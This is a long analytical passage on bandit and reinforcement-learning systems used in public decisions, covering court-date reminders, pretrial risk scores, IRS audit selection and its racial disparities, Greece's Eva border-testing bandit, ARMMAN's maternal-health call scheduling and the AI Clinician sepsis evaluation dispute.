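The same public defender's office has tested text message reminders, a cheaper form of help. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients to receive either text messages before each hearing or no messages.

| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant at first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
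| Any warrant during the study | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed on a warrant | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Reminders cost about 60 cents per defendant per case, so they reduce warrants at the first court date by roughly 4 percentage points per dollar. To match that, a $10 ride would have to raise attendance by about 40 points, which is impossible for a client who already has an 85% chance of attending.

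Earlier trials of text reminders had mixed results. Two, with about 20,000 and 31,000 defendants, found that the rate of missed hearings fell by 9.9 and 8.2 percentage points, but both covered only minor offences. Three smaller trials found no statistically significant effect.

An office would offer a ride days or weeks before the hearing, so the bandit would have to wait that long for each result. The preprint suggests using an earlier signal, such as a client's confirmation, as a proxy. In the reminder trial, 2.9% of the clients who confirmed received a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who did not confirm. Confirmation therefore predicts attendance well, but this may be because reliable people are more likely to reply. Rewarding the bandit for confirmations might not get more people to court.

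Evidence on transport is weaker. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Seattle that gave free transit cards to people leaving jail. Of the 265 people eligible for cards, 47% missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42% of the 203 people in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

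Some of the cards held only $15. Half of those ran out within 22 days, but the hearing came 27 days after release on average. Later participants got two to three months of free travel and used it nearly once a day in the first month, but 49% missed the hearing, the same as in their control group. Covid ended the trial early, so free travel could still have a useful effect. Even on the most optimistic reading of the data, the longer pass cost at least $500 for each missed hearing it prevented.

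The Seattle result casts doubt on the assumption that everyone offered transport will attend court, although it involved transit cards rather than rides to the courthouse. Greiner and Stubenberg (2020), in *Ride Sharing App FTA Study*, registered a more direct test, a pilot trial of free rideshare trips to courthouses in Cambridge and Malden, Massachusetts. J-PAL's *Lowered Failure to Appear in Criminal Cases Through Free Rideshare Transportation* gives the planned size as about 800 people.

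Hennepin County, Minnesota, has offered real rides without using a bandit algorithm. The Star Tribune's *Who says there's no free ride?* (2018) reported a $50,000 grant to start the service. According to the Safety and Justice Challenge, a US initiative to reduce jail populations, the public defender's lawyers later helped clients book trips to court and other essential appointments. A lawyer who knows a client can ask whether transport is the problem, which none of the simulated bandit's data would show.

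### Rides or fewer warrants

A person who misses court goes to jail only if a judge issues a warrant, the police find the person, and a judge then orders them held. Among Santa Clara clients who received warrants between 2019 and 2021, only half went to jail within two years of the missed date. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging judges from issuing warrants might reduce jail time more simply and effectively than providing rides. In the reminder paper, they suggest reserving warrants for the most serious cases, such as when people clearly refuse to cooperate.

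The bandit could never learn this, because its only actions are a ride, a voucher and nothing. Whoever chose those actions had already treated the missed hearing as the client's transport problem and the judge's response as fixed. Changing λ or c₁ would not change either assumption. If issuing fewer warrants kept many people out of jail but slightly lowered attendance, a reward for attendance would count only the drop in attendance.

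The public defender's office could fairly reply that it can buy rides but cannot tell judges what to do, so rides may be the best action within its power. A county or state government has more choices. Days spent in jail would be a better outcome for it to measure, because it could then compare rides, reminders and changes in warrant practice.

### Pretrial risk scores are predictions

Before this help matters, a judge has to decide whether to release the person. The judge can, for example, release them on a promise to return or set cash bail. Someone who can't pay bail stays in jail.

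Many courts give the judge a risk score. One of these, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is used in dozens of US jurisdictions. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk of a missed hearing and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and it flags a risk of violence. The PSA is a fixed predictor that doesn't learn from the decisions that follow. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, and these rules contain the value judgements, such as how high a risk justifies bail.

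Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what will happen without intervention, not whether intervention would help. Suppose bail would cut one defendant's chance of a new arrest from 40% to 38% and another's from 25% to 10%. The score ranks the first defendant as higher risk, but bail would reduce the second defendant's risk far more. Likewise, the clients most likely to miss court may not be the ones a ride would help.

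Imai and colleagues propose basing decisions on what would happen under each option. An official could then specify how bad it is to jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The method estimates these outcomes from past cases, so it too assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. That assumption is more plausible than usual in the Utah courts they studied, because judges there decided from paper files and the researchers obtained the same files. The paper provides a framework for such scores rather than a finished tool.

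### Outcomes that nobody sees

Past decisions also limit what any release system can learn. In the data described in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 45% of the rest eventually got out. About 17% of all defendants stayed in jail. Nobody knows how many of them would have returned to court, so an estimate of the share who would miss court if everyone were released could vary by up to 17 percentage points, depending on what the analyst assumes about them.

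This is the problem of *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants estimates only how people behave if a judge has already considered them safe enough to release, which is narrower than what the court needs to know. Researchers often work with such data. For example, the dataset in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) contains 47,141 defendants, all of whom were released.

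Adding jailed defendants to the data can make matters worse. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that they always appear in court because the jail brings them there. A model trained on those appearances as if they were voluntary would learn that the people judges considered most likely to flee always come to court. Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes in other ways, but all of them depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Reweighting the records fails if judges never release a certain kind of defendant. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

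### Exploration in release decisions

A bandit algorithm would fill the gap by exploring. Suppose judges would jail 1,000 people, and the court instead released 50 of them by lottery. If ten of the 50 missed a hearing, the estimated rate for the whole group would be 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points. To learn this, the court would accept the risk that some of the 50 would commit crimes, and strangers would bear part of that risk. The other 950 would stay in jail because they lost the lottery.

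Jailing people at random would be even harder to defend, and it would not show whether they would have come to court on their own. It could only show other effects of jail, such as its effect on later arrests.

Researchers therefore look for existing variation in judges' decisions. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict ones would jail, and researchers can observe those defendants' outcomes. This method provides no information about people whom every judge would jail.

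Another approach is to randomise the advice. In Utah, and in a separate trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether judges saw the PSA. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) points out that people re-enter the Wisconsin trial only if they are arrested again, which complicates the data. A bandit that learned from every case would have the same problem.

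In the Utah data, which cover 9,855 first arrests, judges released 18.3% of defendants without bail when they did not see the score and 23.6% when they did. The trial therefore led to the release of about five more defendants in every hundred without bail, without randomly assigning anyone to jail. Its results cannot show what would have happened if judges had also released the much larger group for whom they would have set bail whether or not they saw the score.

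## Tax audits and border health tests

Tax offices, like courts, have a selective labels problem, because they learn how much tax a return leaves out only if an examiner checks it. But auditing people at random is far less risky than releasing defendants at random. So was testing travellers at random at the Greek border in 2020, when officials had too few COVID-19 tests for everyone. Researchers designed a bandit for each of these tasks. Greece used its bandit at the border for nearly three months, while researchers tested the American tax bandit only on records of past audits.

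### A bandit for choosing tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audits. Its National Research Program picks about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups based on income and tax credits, and examiners check each return almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it put at $441 billion in 2019. Operational audits, which aim to recover money, target returns that look wrong and usually cover only a few issues.

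In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), including three IRS employees, modelled audit selection as a contextual bandit. Each return is a possible action, described by 500 features such as total income. The reward is the extra tax that the audit finds, called the adjustment. Every year the system picks a batch of returns. Its objective is to find as much unreported tax as possible while using the same audits to keep an unbiased estimate of average misreporting, meaning one that would be right on average over many repetitions. The estimation goal came partly from the US Office of Management and Budget, which asked agencies in its 2018 guidelines for statistically valid estimates of improper payments.

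The two goals conflict, as they do for environmental inspectors, because auditing only the most suspicious returns would distort the estimate. The team's method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, gives every return a known chance of an audit:

1. A model made of many decision trees predicts the adjustment for each return.
2. A formula turns the predictions into scores. One setting controls how strongly the scores favour high predictions.
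3. The algorithm groups returns with similar scores into bins.
4. For each audit, it draws a bin, with higher-scoring bins more likely, and then picks a return at random from that bin.
5. When the results arrive, it weights each one by the inverse of that return's chance of selection, and retrains the model.

Suppose 1,000 people file returns. The high-risk bin holds 100 returns that understate tax by $5,000 on average, and the low-risk bin holds 900 that understate it by $200 on average, so the average across all returns is $680. The agency audits 40 returns from the first bin and ten from the second and finds $202,000 in understated tax, whereas 50 random audits would find about $34,000. The average per audit is $4,040, about six times the true average. To correct for this, the agency can weight each audited return by the number of returns it represents, which is 2.5 for high-risk returns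 and 90 for low-risk ones. The weighted total is $200,000 × 2.5 + $2,000 × 90 = $680,000, or $680 per return.

Like other weighted estimates, this one can vary widely. If one of the ten low-risk audits found $5,000 instead of $200, the estimate would rise from $680 to $1,112. Designers can limit this variation by setting a minimum chance of selection for each bin, which reduces revenue somewhat.

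### Results on past audits

The team tested the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result for every return the algorithm might choose. Each year, the algorithm could pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year late. The team repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits finding less than $200 |
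|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The four targeted methods found similar amounts of tax, with overlapping confidence intervals. Adaptive Bin Sampling had almost no bias, but any single estimate could be far off. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, was 25% to 31%, compared with about 10% for the method with 10% random choice. An agency that wanted the closest estimate from one small batch might reasonably accept the bias. Henderson and colleagues reject that option for most public agencies because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. Random errors also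 shrink as the number of audits grows, and a real programme would carry out far more than 600 audits a year.

Selecting only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, although this method never deliberately explores. The selected returns still varied widely because the mix of returns changed every year and the model made mistakes. In this test, random selection mattered much more for the estimate than for revenue.

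The methods that found more tax also tended to select people with higher incomes for audit. The upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, selected people with incomes above $1 million especially often but found no more tax. Audit results vary widely at high incomes, which may have kept the bonus high even where there was little left to learn.

The reward does not subtract the cost of an audit to the IRS or the taxpayer. The test also does not account for how people might fill in their returns differently once they know whom the IRS targets.

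In 2022, Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating the results of "this and related research" into its selection methods. Their statement does not show that the bandit ever chose a live audit. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), describes a new scoring model and two machine learning pilots at the IRS, but no bandit.

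### Audit rates of Black taxpayers

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied records of about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 operational IRS audits. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the team used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

The calculation starts with the share of Black people in the population, about 12%, or odds of 12 to 88. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, her surname three times as common, and living in her neighbourhood four times as common. Multiplying the odds by 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 gives a probability of about 77% that she is Black. This treats the three clues as independent within each racial group, which is probably not quite true. The team compared its estimates with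 the race reported by about 2.5 million registered voters in North Carolina and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

The team then used these probabilities to estimate audit rates in two ways. The first method counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, which mixes the two groups and makes the gap between them look too small. The second fits a straight line to show how audit rates rise with the probability of being Black. It makes the gap look too large if people with higher probabilities are audited more for other reasons, such as lower incomes. The North Carolina data showed errors in these two directions, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

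On that basis, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, while the audit rate for the whole population was 0.54%.

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* attributes 78% of the gap to higher audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants, 14% to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often, and 8% to differences among people who did not claim it.

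### Overclaimed credits or total tax

A largely automated programme called the Dependent Database, which looks for people who claim credits they are not entitled to, selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns. To find out how much this target mattered, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other selection algorithms using nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

Suppose one claimant hides business income. He avoids $6,000 in tax and, because his income looks low, also receives $2,000 too much in credits. Another claimant wrongly claims a child and receives $4,000 too much in credits. An algorithm that ranks people by overclaimed credits would select the second claimant for audit first. If it ranked them by all unreported tax, it would select the first claimant first, because his total is $8,000.

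In the simulations, an algorithm aimed at overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, while one aimed at total underreported tax selected them at a lower rate. The EITC claimants with the most unreported tax tended to have business income and were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children, which require, for example, that a child live with the claimant for more than half the year and be related to the claimant in one of several specified ways.

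The target explains much but not all of the gap. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, and their higher rate of overclaiming explains only part of the difference. Missing data may be another reason. TIGTA reports that government records often lacked fathers' Social Security numbers, particularly for Black and Hispanic fathers, which made it harder to confirm that a child was theirs.

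An agency can also aim for a high probability of finding something wrong. A return with a 90% chance of a $1,000 underpayment would then rank above one with a 40% chance of a $10,000 underpayment, although the expected values are $900 and $4,000. The IRS division that audits these credits tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. The division usually counts an audit as a change if the taxpayer never answers the letter, so even audits of people who moved and missed the letter would usually lower the no-change rate.

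The IRS had practical reasons to concentrate on credits. Roughly a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and checking a claim by mail costs much less than examining a business. When the IRS audits a claim before paying the refund, it doesn't have to recover the money later. Audits aimed at total underreported tax would find more of it, but each audit would cost more.

Politics also influenced the target. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a 1997 deal between the Clinton administration and House Republicans that kept the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement. An advisory subcommittee wrote in the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) that outside pressure over overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set the algorithms.

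### The response of the IRS

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. In the 2024 fiscal year, the division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. It moved much of its staff time to other audits and largely replaced its selection model with a new one.

Auditing fewer people freezes fewer refunds but does not by itself make selection more equal. If the IRS audited 3% of Black claimants and 1% of others, halving both rates would narrow the gap from two percentage points to one, but Black claimants would still be three times as likely to be audited. The new selection model could change that ratio. The IRS had done a preliminary analysis of the model's effect on racial disparities but would not report findings until most of the audits had closed.

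The agency also planned two pilots. One compares how well a machine learning model and the Dependent Database find ineligible claims. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for false business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or similar credits. It follows up on Elzayn and colleagues' finding that such audits could bring in more money with less disparity.

As of May 2025, the IRS had set no numerical goal for reducing the disparity. Officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, whatever their race. TIGTA objected that it was unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race, and that the agency could not judge its progress without goals. The IRS agreed to check the demographics of its audits every year.

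### Eva at the Greek border

From 6 August to 30 October 2020, a contextual bandit called Eva chose which travellers entering Greece should take a COVID-19 test. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe its design in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*.

The researchers built it with the Greek government and gave it two goals: to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible, and to keep reliable estimates of infection rates among travellers from different places. Officials also used the estimates to set travel rules and to position mobile testing units.

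At the height of the season, about 41,800 households arrived each day, and Greece could test roughly one arrival in six. Every household had to fill in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva used the country and region of origin, age group and gender to sort travellers into types. One type might be everyone arriving from Madrid. Details such as occupation or medical history might have improved the predictions, but collecting them would have been more intrusive.

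Only about 0.2% of travellers were infected, so results for a type of traveller with few tests could mislead. One positive in 50 tests gives a rate of 2%, ten times the average, but could easily be chance. Eva used *empirical Bayes*, which pulls estimates based on few tests towards what is typical. In a simple version, each type might start with 500 imaginary tests, one of them positive. The estimate for the type with 50 real tests would then be 2 out of 550, or 0.36%. A type with 100 positives in 5,000 real tests would stay close to 2%, at 1.84%.

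Eva then divided the day's tests among the types using a rule based on the *Gittins index*, which scores each option on both its estimated reward and the value of learning more about it. If two types have the same estimated infection rate, the one with fewer recent tests gets the higher score.

Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and remote ports had unreliable internet, so Eva fixed all its choices at the start of each day. An ordinary bandit might send far too many tests to one uncertain type while it waited for results. Eva avoided this by accounting in advance for the information it expected from tests. For example, if 100 tests are planned for a type with an estimated rate of 1%, Eva can assume that one will be positive. The estimate stays at 1%, but the uncertainty falls, so the next tests can go to other types. Eva also had to stay within each port's daily limit on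 tests.

Some of Eva's main ideas resemble those that advertisers use to place ads on social media (Medical Xpress, 2021). The team could not simply reuse an advertising algorithm because of the delays, the port limits and the changing infection rates. They also chose methods that officials and epidemiologists could follow and adjust, because the government had to trust the recommendations during a crisis.

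### The estimated gain over random testing

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms in August and September as random testing would have with the same number of tests. In the quieter period afterwards, it found an estimated 1.36 times as many. Random testing is a relevant comparison because Greece had originally planned to use it.

Greece did not run a random policy alongside Eva, so the comparison with random testing is a counterfactual estimate. Inverse propensity weighting can produce such an estimate from Eva's own records. Suppose 100,000 people arrive, 20,000 of them of a high-risk type, and the system tests 5,000 people of that type and 5,000 of the others. It finds 30 infections among the high-risk travellers and five among the others. Each high-risk result stands for four travellers and each of the others for 16, so the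 estimated total is 30 × 4 + 5 × 16 = 200 infections, or 0.2% of arrivals. Ten thousand random tests would have found about 20 infections, while the targeted tests found 35, or 1.75 times as many. The calculation is sound only if the people tested are typical of their type.

A harder comparison is with rules that test travellers according to their country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. In the peak season, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these rules would have. Bastani and colleagues attribute this advantage to Eva learning from recent test results at the border.

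These figures count only infections found, so they do not show how many later cases Eva prevented. Fair Observer (2021) says the system helped contain cases and deaths in Greece, but the comparison with random testing cannot establish that.

### Why the border had an easier objective

Agreeing on an objective was easier for Eva's border tests than it is for tax audits. A test is positive or negative, the result arrives within two days, and finding an extra infection is useful to almost everyone. A tax agency can select audits to find overclaimed credits, to find the most unreported tax in total, or to reduce the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. Each objective leads it to audit a different group of people, and most audit results take about a year.

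Some choices at the border were still contested. Counting all infections equally gives no extra weight to an infected traveller heading for an island with a small hospital. Eva's estimates also informed decisions to tighten the rules for particular countries, which were diplomatically sensitive. But officials could make those decisions separately, without changing which infections Eva was designed to find.

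### What random examination costs and what it reveals

A random tax audit takes much longer than the swab a traveller had in a random border test, because the examiner goes through nearly the whole return. At the rates in the IRS test, 600 random audits a year would include about 319 that found little or no unpaid tax, compared with 226 under the higher-revenue version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. Such audits can seem unfair to people who did nothing wrong, and may affect how they comply later.

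Targeted audits can also cause hardship for the people audited. About two thirds of EITC audits take place before the refund is paid, so a low-income family may wait months for money it is counting on. Some people who are entitled to the credit stop claiming it after an audit.

Without some tests or audits of people who look low-risk, however, an agency may not notice that its predictions are wrong. If Eva had tested only the riskiest types of traveller, it would soon have had no recent data on the others. Suppose the infection rate in one of those other types rises from 0.1% to 1%. With 200 tests of that type, the chance of at least one positive rises from 18% to 87%. With no tests, the agency would not detect the rise until infected travellers started to make others ill.

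Random audits helped reveal a different kind of error at the IRS. Elzayn and colleagues needed them to estimate what the IRS would have found with a different target. Their estimates showed that the focus on credits drove much of the racial gap. Yet the IRS has been cutting its random audits and faces pressure to cut them further.

A thorough audit may still miss some of the income that wealthy people hide, so a model may underestimate how much they owe even if it is trained on random audits.

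## Maternal health calls and treatment of sepsis

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health advice by telephone to women during pregnancy and for a year after birth. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can telephone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they can reach only a few hundred a week out of many thousands, so ARMMAN has to choose which women to help with a call.

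### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that ARMMAN used to choose which women to call. It treats the task as a *restless bandit*, in which each person's state keeps changing whether or not anyone acts, unlike a classic bandit, where an option that nobody picks stays as it was. A woman is "engaged" in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for each engaged woman and 0 for each other woman, and the number of calls per week is constrained.

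Despite the name, this is reinforcement learning proper, because a call this week affects rewards in later weeks. Finding the best schedule for thousands of women together would take far too much computation, so the system uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988 and scores each woman separately. The planner is given an imaginary bonus for every week in which it does not call her. Her *Whittle index* is the size of bonus that would make calling and not calling equally good, and the system calls the women with the highest indices.

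Suppose two women have both stopped listening, and that calls make no difference to women who are already listening.

| Chance of listening next week | Woman A | Woman B |
|---|---|---|
| Not listening now, no call | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Not listening now, call | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Listening now | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A call raises A's chance by 30 percentage points and B's by 20, so a planner that looked only at next week would call A. But A often starts listening again by herself, while B rarely does. In this simple case the index is

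γ × gain from the call × 1 / [1 − γ × (chance if listening − chance if not listening)]

where both chances are those without a call. The last factor is the extra listening, now and later, that follows if she is listening this week. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 1.10 weeks for A and 3.57 for B. The indices are 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.10 = 0.30 and 0.9 × 0.2 × 3.57 = 0.64, so the system calls B first.

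### The field study

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on 23,003 women. No woman had received enough calls for the team to estimate how her own listening was likely to change. They therefore sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls, then matched new women to a cluster by details such as age, education and income.

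The team randomly assigned the women to three groups for a seven-week trial starting in April 2021. All the women received the recorded messages and could ask for a call. Health workers also made about 225 calls a week in each of two groups. They used the restless bandit to choose whom to call in one group and called women in order of enrolment in the other. Listening usually declines over time, so the team counted how many fewer women were engaged each week than at the start, then added up the weekly figures.

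| Group | Total fall over seven weeks | Reduction compared with no extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| No extra calls | 1,944 | |
| Calls in order of enrolment | 1,843 | 5.2% |
| Calls chosen by the restless bandit | 1,322 | 32.0% |

The bandit's 1,575 or so calls therefore saved 622 weeks of listening, or about four weeks for every ten calls. The difference from no extra calls is statistically significant (p = 0.044). The evidence that the bandit did better than calling in order of enrolment is weaker. Its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, though Mate and colleagues call that result significant too.

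In the first week, all the women the bandit chose were not listening, compared with 64% of those called in order of enrolment. The bandit also favoured clusters where a call seemed likely to work. Like woman B, about 48% of the women in the study had less than a 20% chance of resuming in a given week without a call. In simulations with many such women, planning only one week ahead could do worse than calling women at random.

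### SAHELI in use

SAHELI went live in April 2022 and had served about 350,000 mothers by 2024. The research project ended in summer 2025.

The researchers first trained a model to predict each woman's chances accurately and then calculated the indices. They later switched to *decision-focused learning* because a prediction error matters only if it changes who gets a call. This method adjusts the predictions to raise the reward of the resulting calls, as estimated from past records by off-policy evaluation. In a trial with three groups of 3,000 women and 300 calls a week for six weeks, it reduced the fall in listening by 31% compared with no calls, while a version trained for accuracy reduced it by 10%.

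ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change, so the live system could choose each woman only once. According to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, and the team tested for fairness using income and education. These tests may miss a disadvantage linked to caste among women with similar incomes.

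### Does listening lead to better health?

ARMMAN wants healthier mothers and babies, and listening to its messages is a proxy for that. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) cites earlier research that linked the messages to better knowledge of infant care and to babies' birth weight. That research supports sending the messages, but a few extra weeks of listening after a call could have a much smaller effect.

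Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, looked for that effect. They randomly split 34,453 women who had enrolled in late 2023 into two groups. The algorithm made a list of women to call in each group, but health workers called only the women on the first group's list. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman was in later surveyed 701 women from the first list and 850 from the second.

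The table shows the three results that Dasgupta and colleagues highlight, for women who enrolled in the first two months.

| Mother's answer | Not called | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The survey had 23 questions, so chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average. The questions without a significant difference included those about breastfeeding and supplements during pregnancy. Women who enrolled in the third month showed no significant benefit at all. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that this was because these women already listened more to the calls.

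They interpret the third row as better knowledge of the baby's weight, but the question seems to measure the weight itself. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew the weight, and an answer counted as correct if the baby weighed at least 2.5, presumably kilograms. A difference in birth weight would matter more than a difference in knowledge, but it may not be due to the calls. Everyone surveyed in the called group had answered the health worker's call, while the other group included women who would not have answered one. Women who answer such calls may also take better care of their health in other ways.

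Talking to a health worker could also help without any extra listening. These results do not justify Verma and colleagues' conclusion that the research "confirmed" that greater engagement directly improves health behaviour.

### Writing officials' priorities into the reward

SAHELI's reward for a week of listening is the same for every woman. An official who wants to favour women with high-risk pregnancies can set a higher reward for their listening, but it is hard to tell in advance how many calls a given reward will shift to them. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) describes a method that learns the rewards from experts' instructions. The method sent more calls to high-risk women, possibly at the expense of others. Before the new rewards are adopted, the expert sees a summary of who would get calls and can reject the rewards.

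*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, Google's Gemini Pro, to turn written requests into rewards. The model writes several reward formulas as code. A simulator shows which groups would benefit under each, and the model picks the best formula and tries to improve it.

The team tested 16 requests in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers and did not deploy the method. They also wrote their own formula for each request for comparison. On a scale where random calls score 0 and the team's formula scores 1, the language model averaged 0.93 and SAHELI's equal reward averaged 0.57.

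The model's formulas could still differ greatly from the team's. To favour the oldest mothers, the team gave a week of listening 2.1 points for a woman in the oldest group and 0.1 for anyone else, while one of the model's formulas gave 1.2 and 1. A request to favour "technically challenged" women was also ambiguous. The team meant women who relied on a phone belonging to their husband or family, but one of the model's formulas favoured women who used their husband's phone and had enrolled through certain organisations.

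When a request names two groups, their interests can conflict. For example, an official might ask to prioritise low-income women and older women. One formula could reward listening only by women who are both. Another could give a point for each description that fits, so that older women with low incomes count twice as much as women who fit only one. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the earlier method sometimes strongly favoured one group or left one of the two worse off. Favouring low-income women could also reduce listening among highly educated women, whom the request did not mention.

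In their version, the language model only proposes formulas. A separate program scores each formula against each priority, and the official chooses how to combine the scores, for example by taking the highest total or by protecting the group that gains least. The official can also add a priority to leave other groups' results unchanged. In simulations, adding this priority cut a measure of unintended shifts from 0.316 to 0.099, and the favoured groups still gained. Asking the language model to avoid such shifts hardly reduced them and eliminated the favoured groups' gain. The simulations used partly invented effects of calls because real data on calls were too sparse.

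### The AI Clinician

ARMMAN could test its system by randomising telephone calls, which carried little risk. Randomising drug doses in intensive care is far more dangerous, so researchers have relied on hospital records. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

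In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which applies reinforcement learning proper to sepsis treatment. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) summarises the design. The system sorts patients' measurements into 750 states and, in each state, chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It estimates from records how patients move between states after each treatment, then repeatedly improves its policy to reduce deaths.

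Each step lasts four hours, and the reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days. On average, the system recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. Its creators tested it only on patient records. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), their reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, describes the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

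### The dispute over its evaluation

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in most runs of the same kind of off-policy evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored better than the doctors. To see how this can happen, suppose 60 patients have mild sepsis and receive no drugs, and 57 survive. Another 40 are severely ill and all receive drugs, and 24 survive. Overall, 81% of the doctors' patients survive. The evaluation can use only the patients who received no drugs to score the no-drug policy, so the policy's estimated survival rate is 57 out of 60, or 95%.

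Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score reflects the healthiest patients but denied that their own system benefited in the same way. They argued that if it had, it would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to do nothing, though the patients whose treatment matched its advice may still have been unusual in some other way.

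The average record contains about 14 decisions, so few patients are likely to have been treated as the system advised at every step. Its creators accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimator could be biased. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes a successor that scored better than doctors on three estimators, but all three also relied on records.

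*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a related objection from 2019, that a rare treatment can look better than a common one by luck. Severely ill patients mostly receive the same few treatments, and many of them die, so those treatments have low estimated values. If 500 of 1,000 patients survive with the usual treatment and four of five survive with a rare one, an algorithm that compares 50% with 80% will recommend the rare one. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had excluded rarely used treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment to more than 5% of patients, but in the other 237 they had given it to 5% or fewer.

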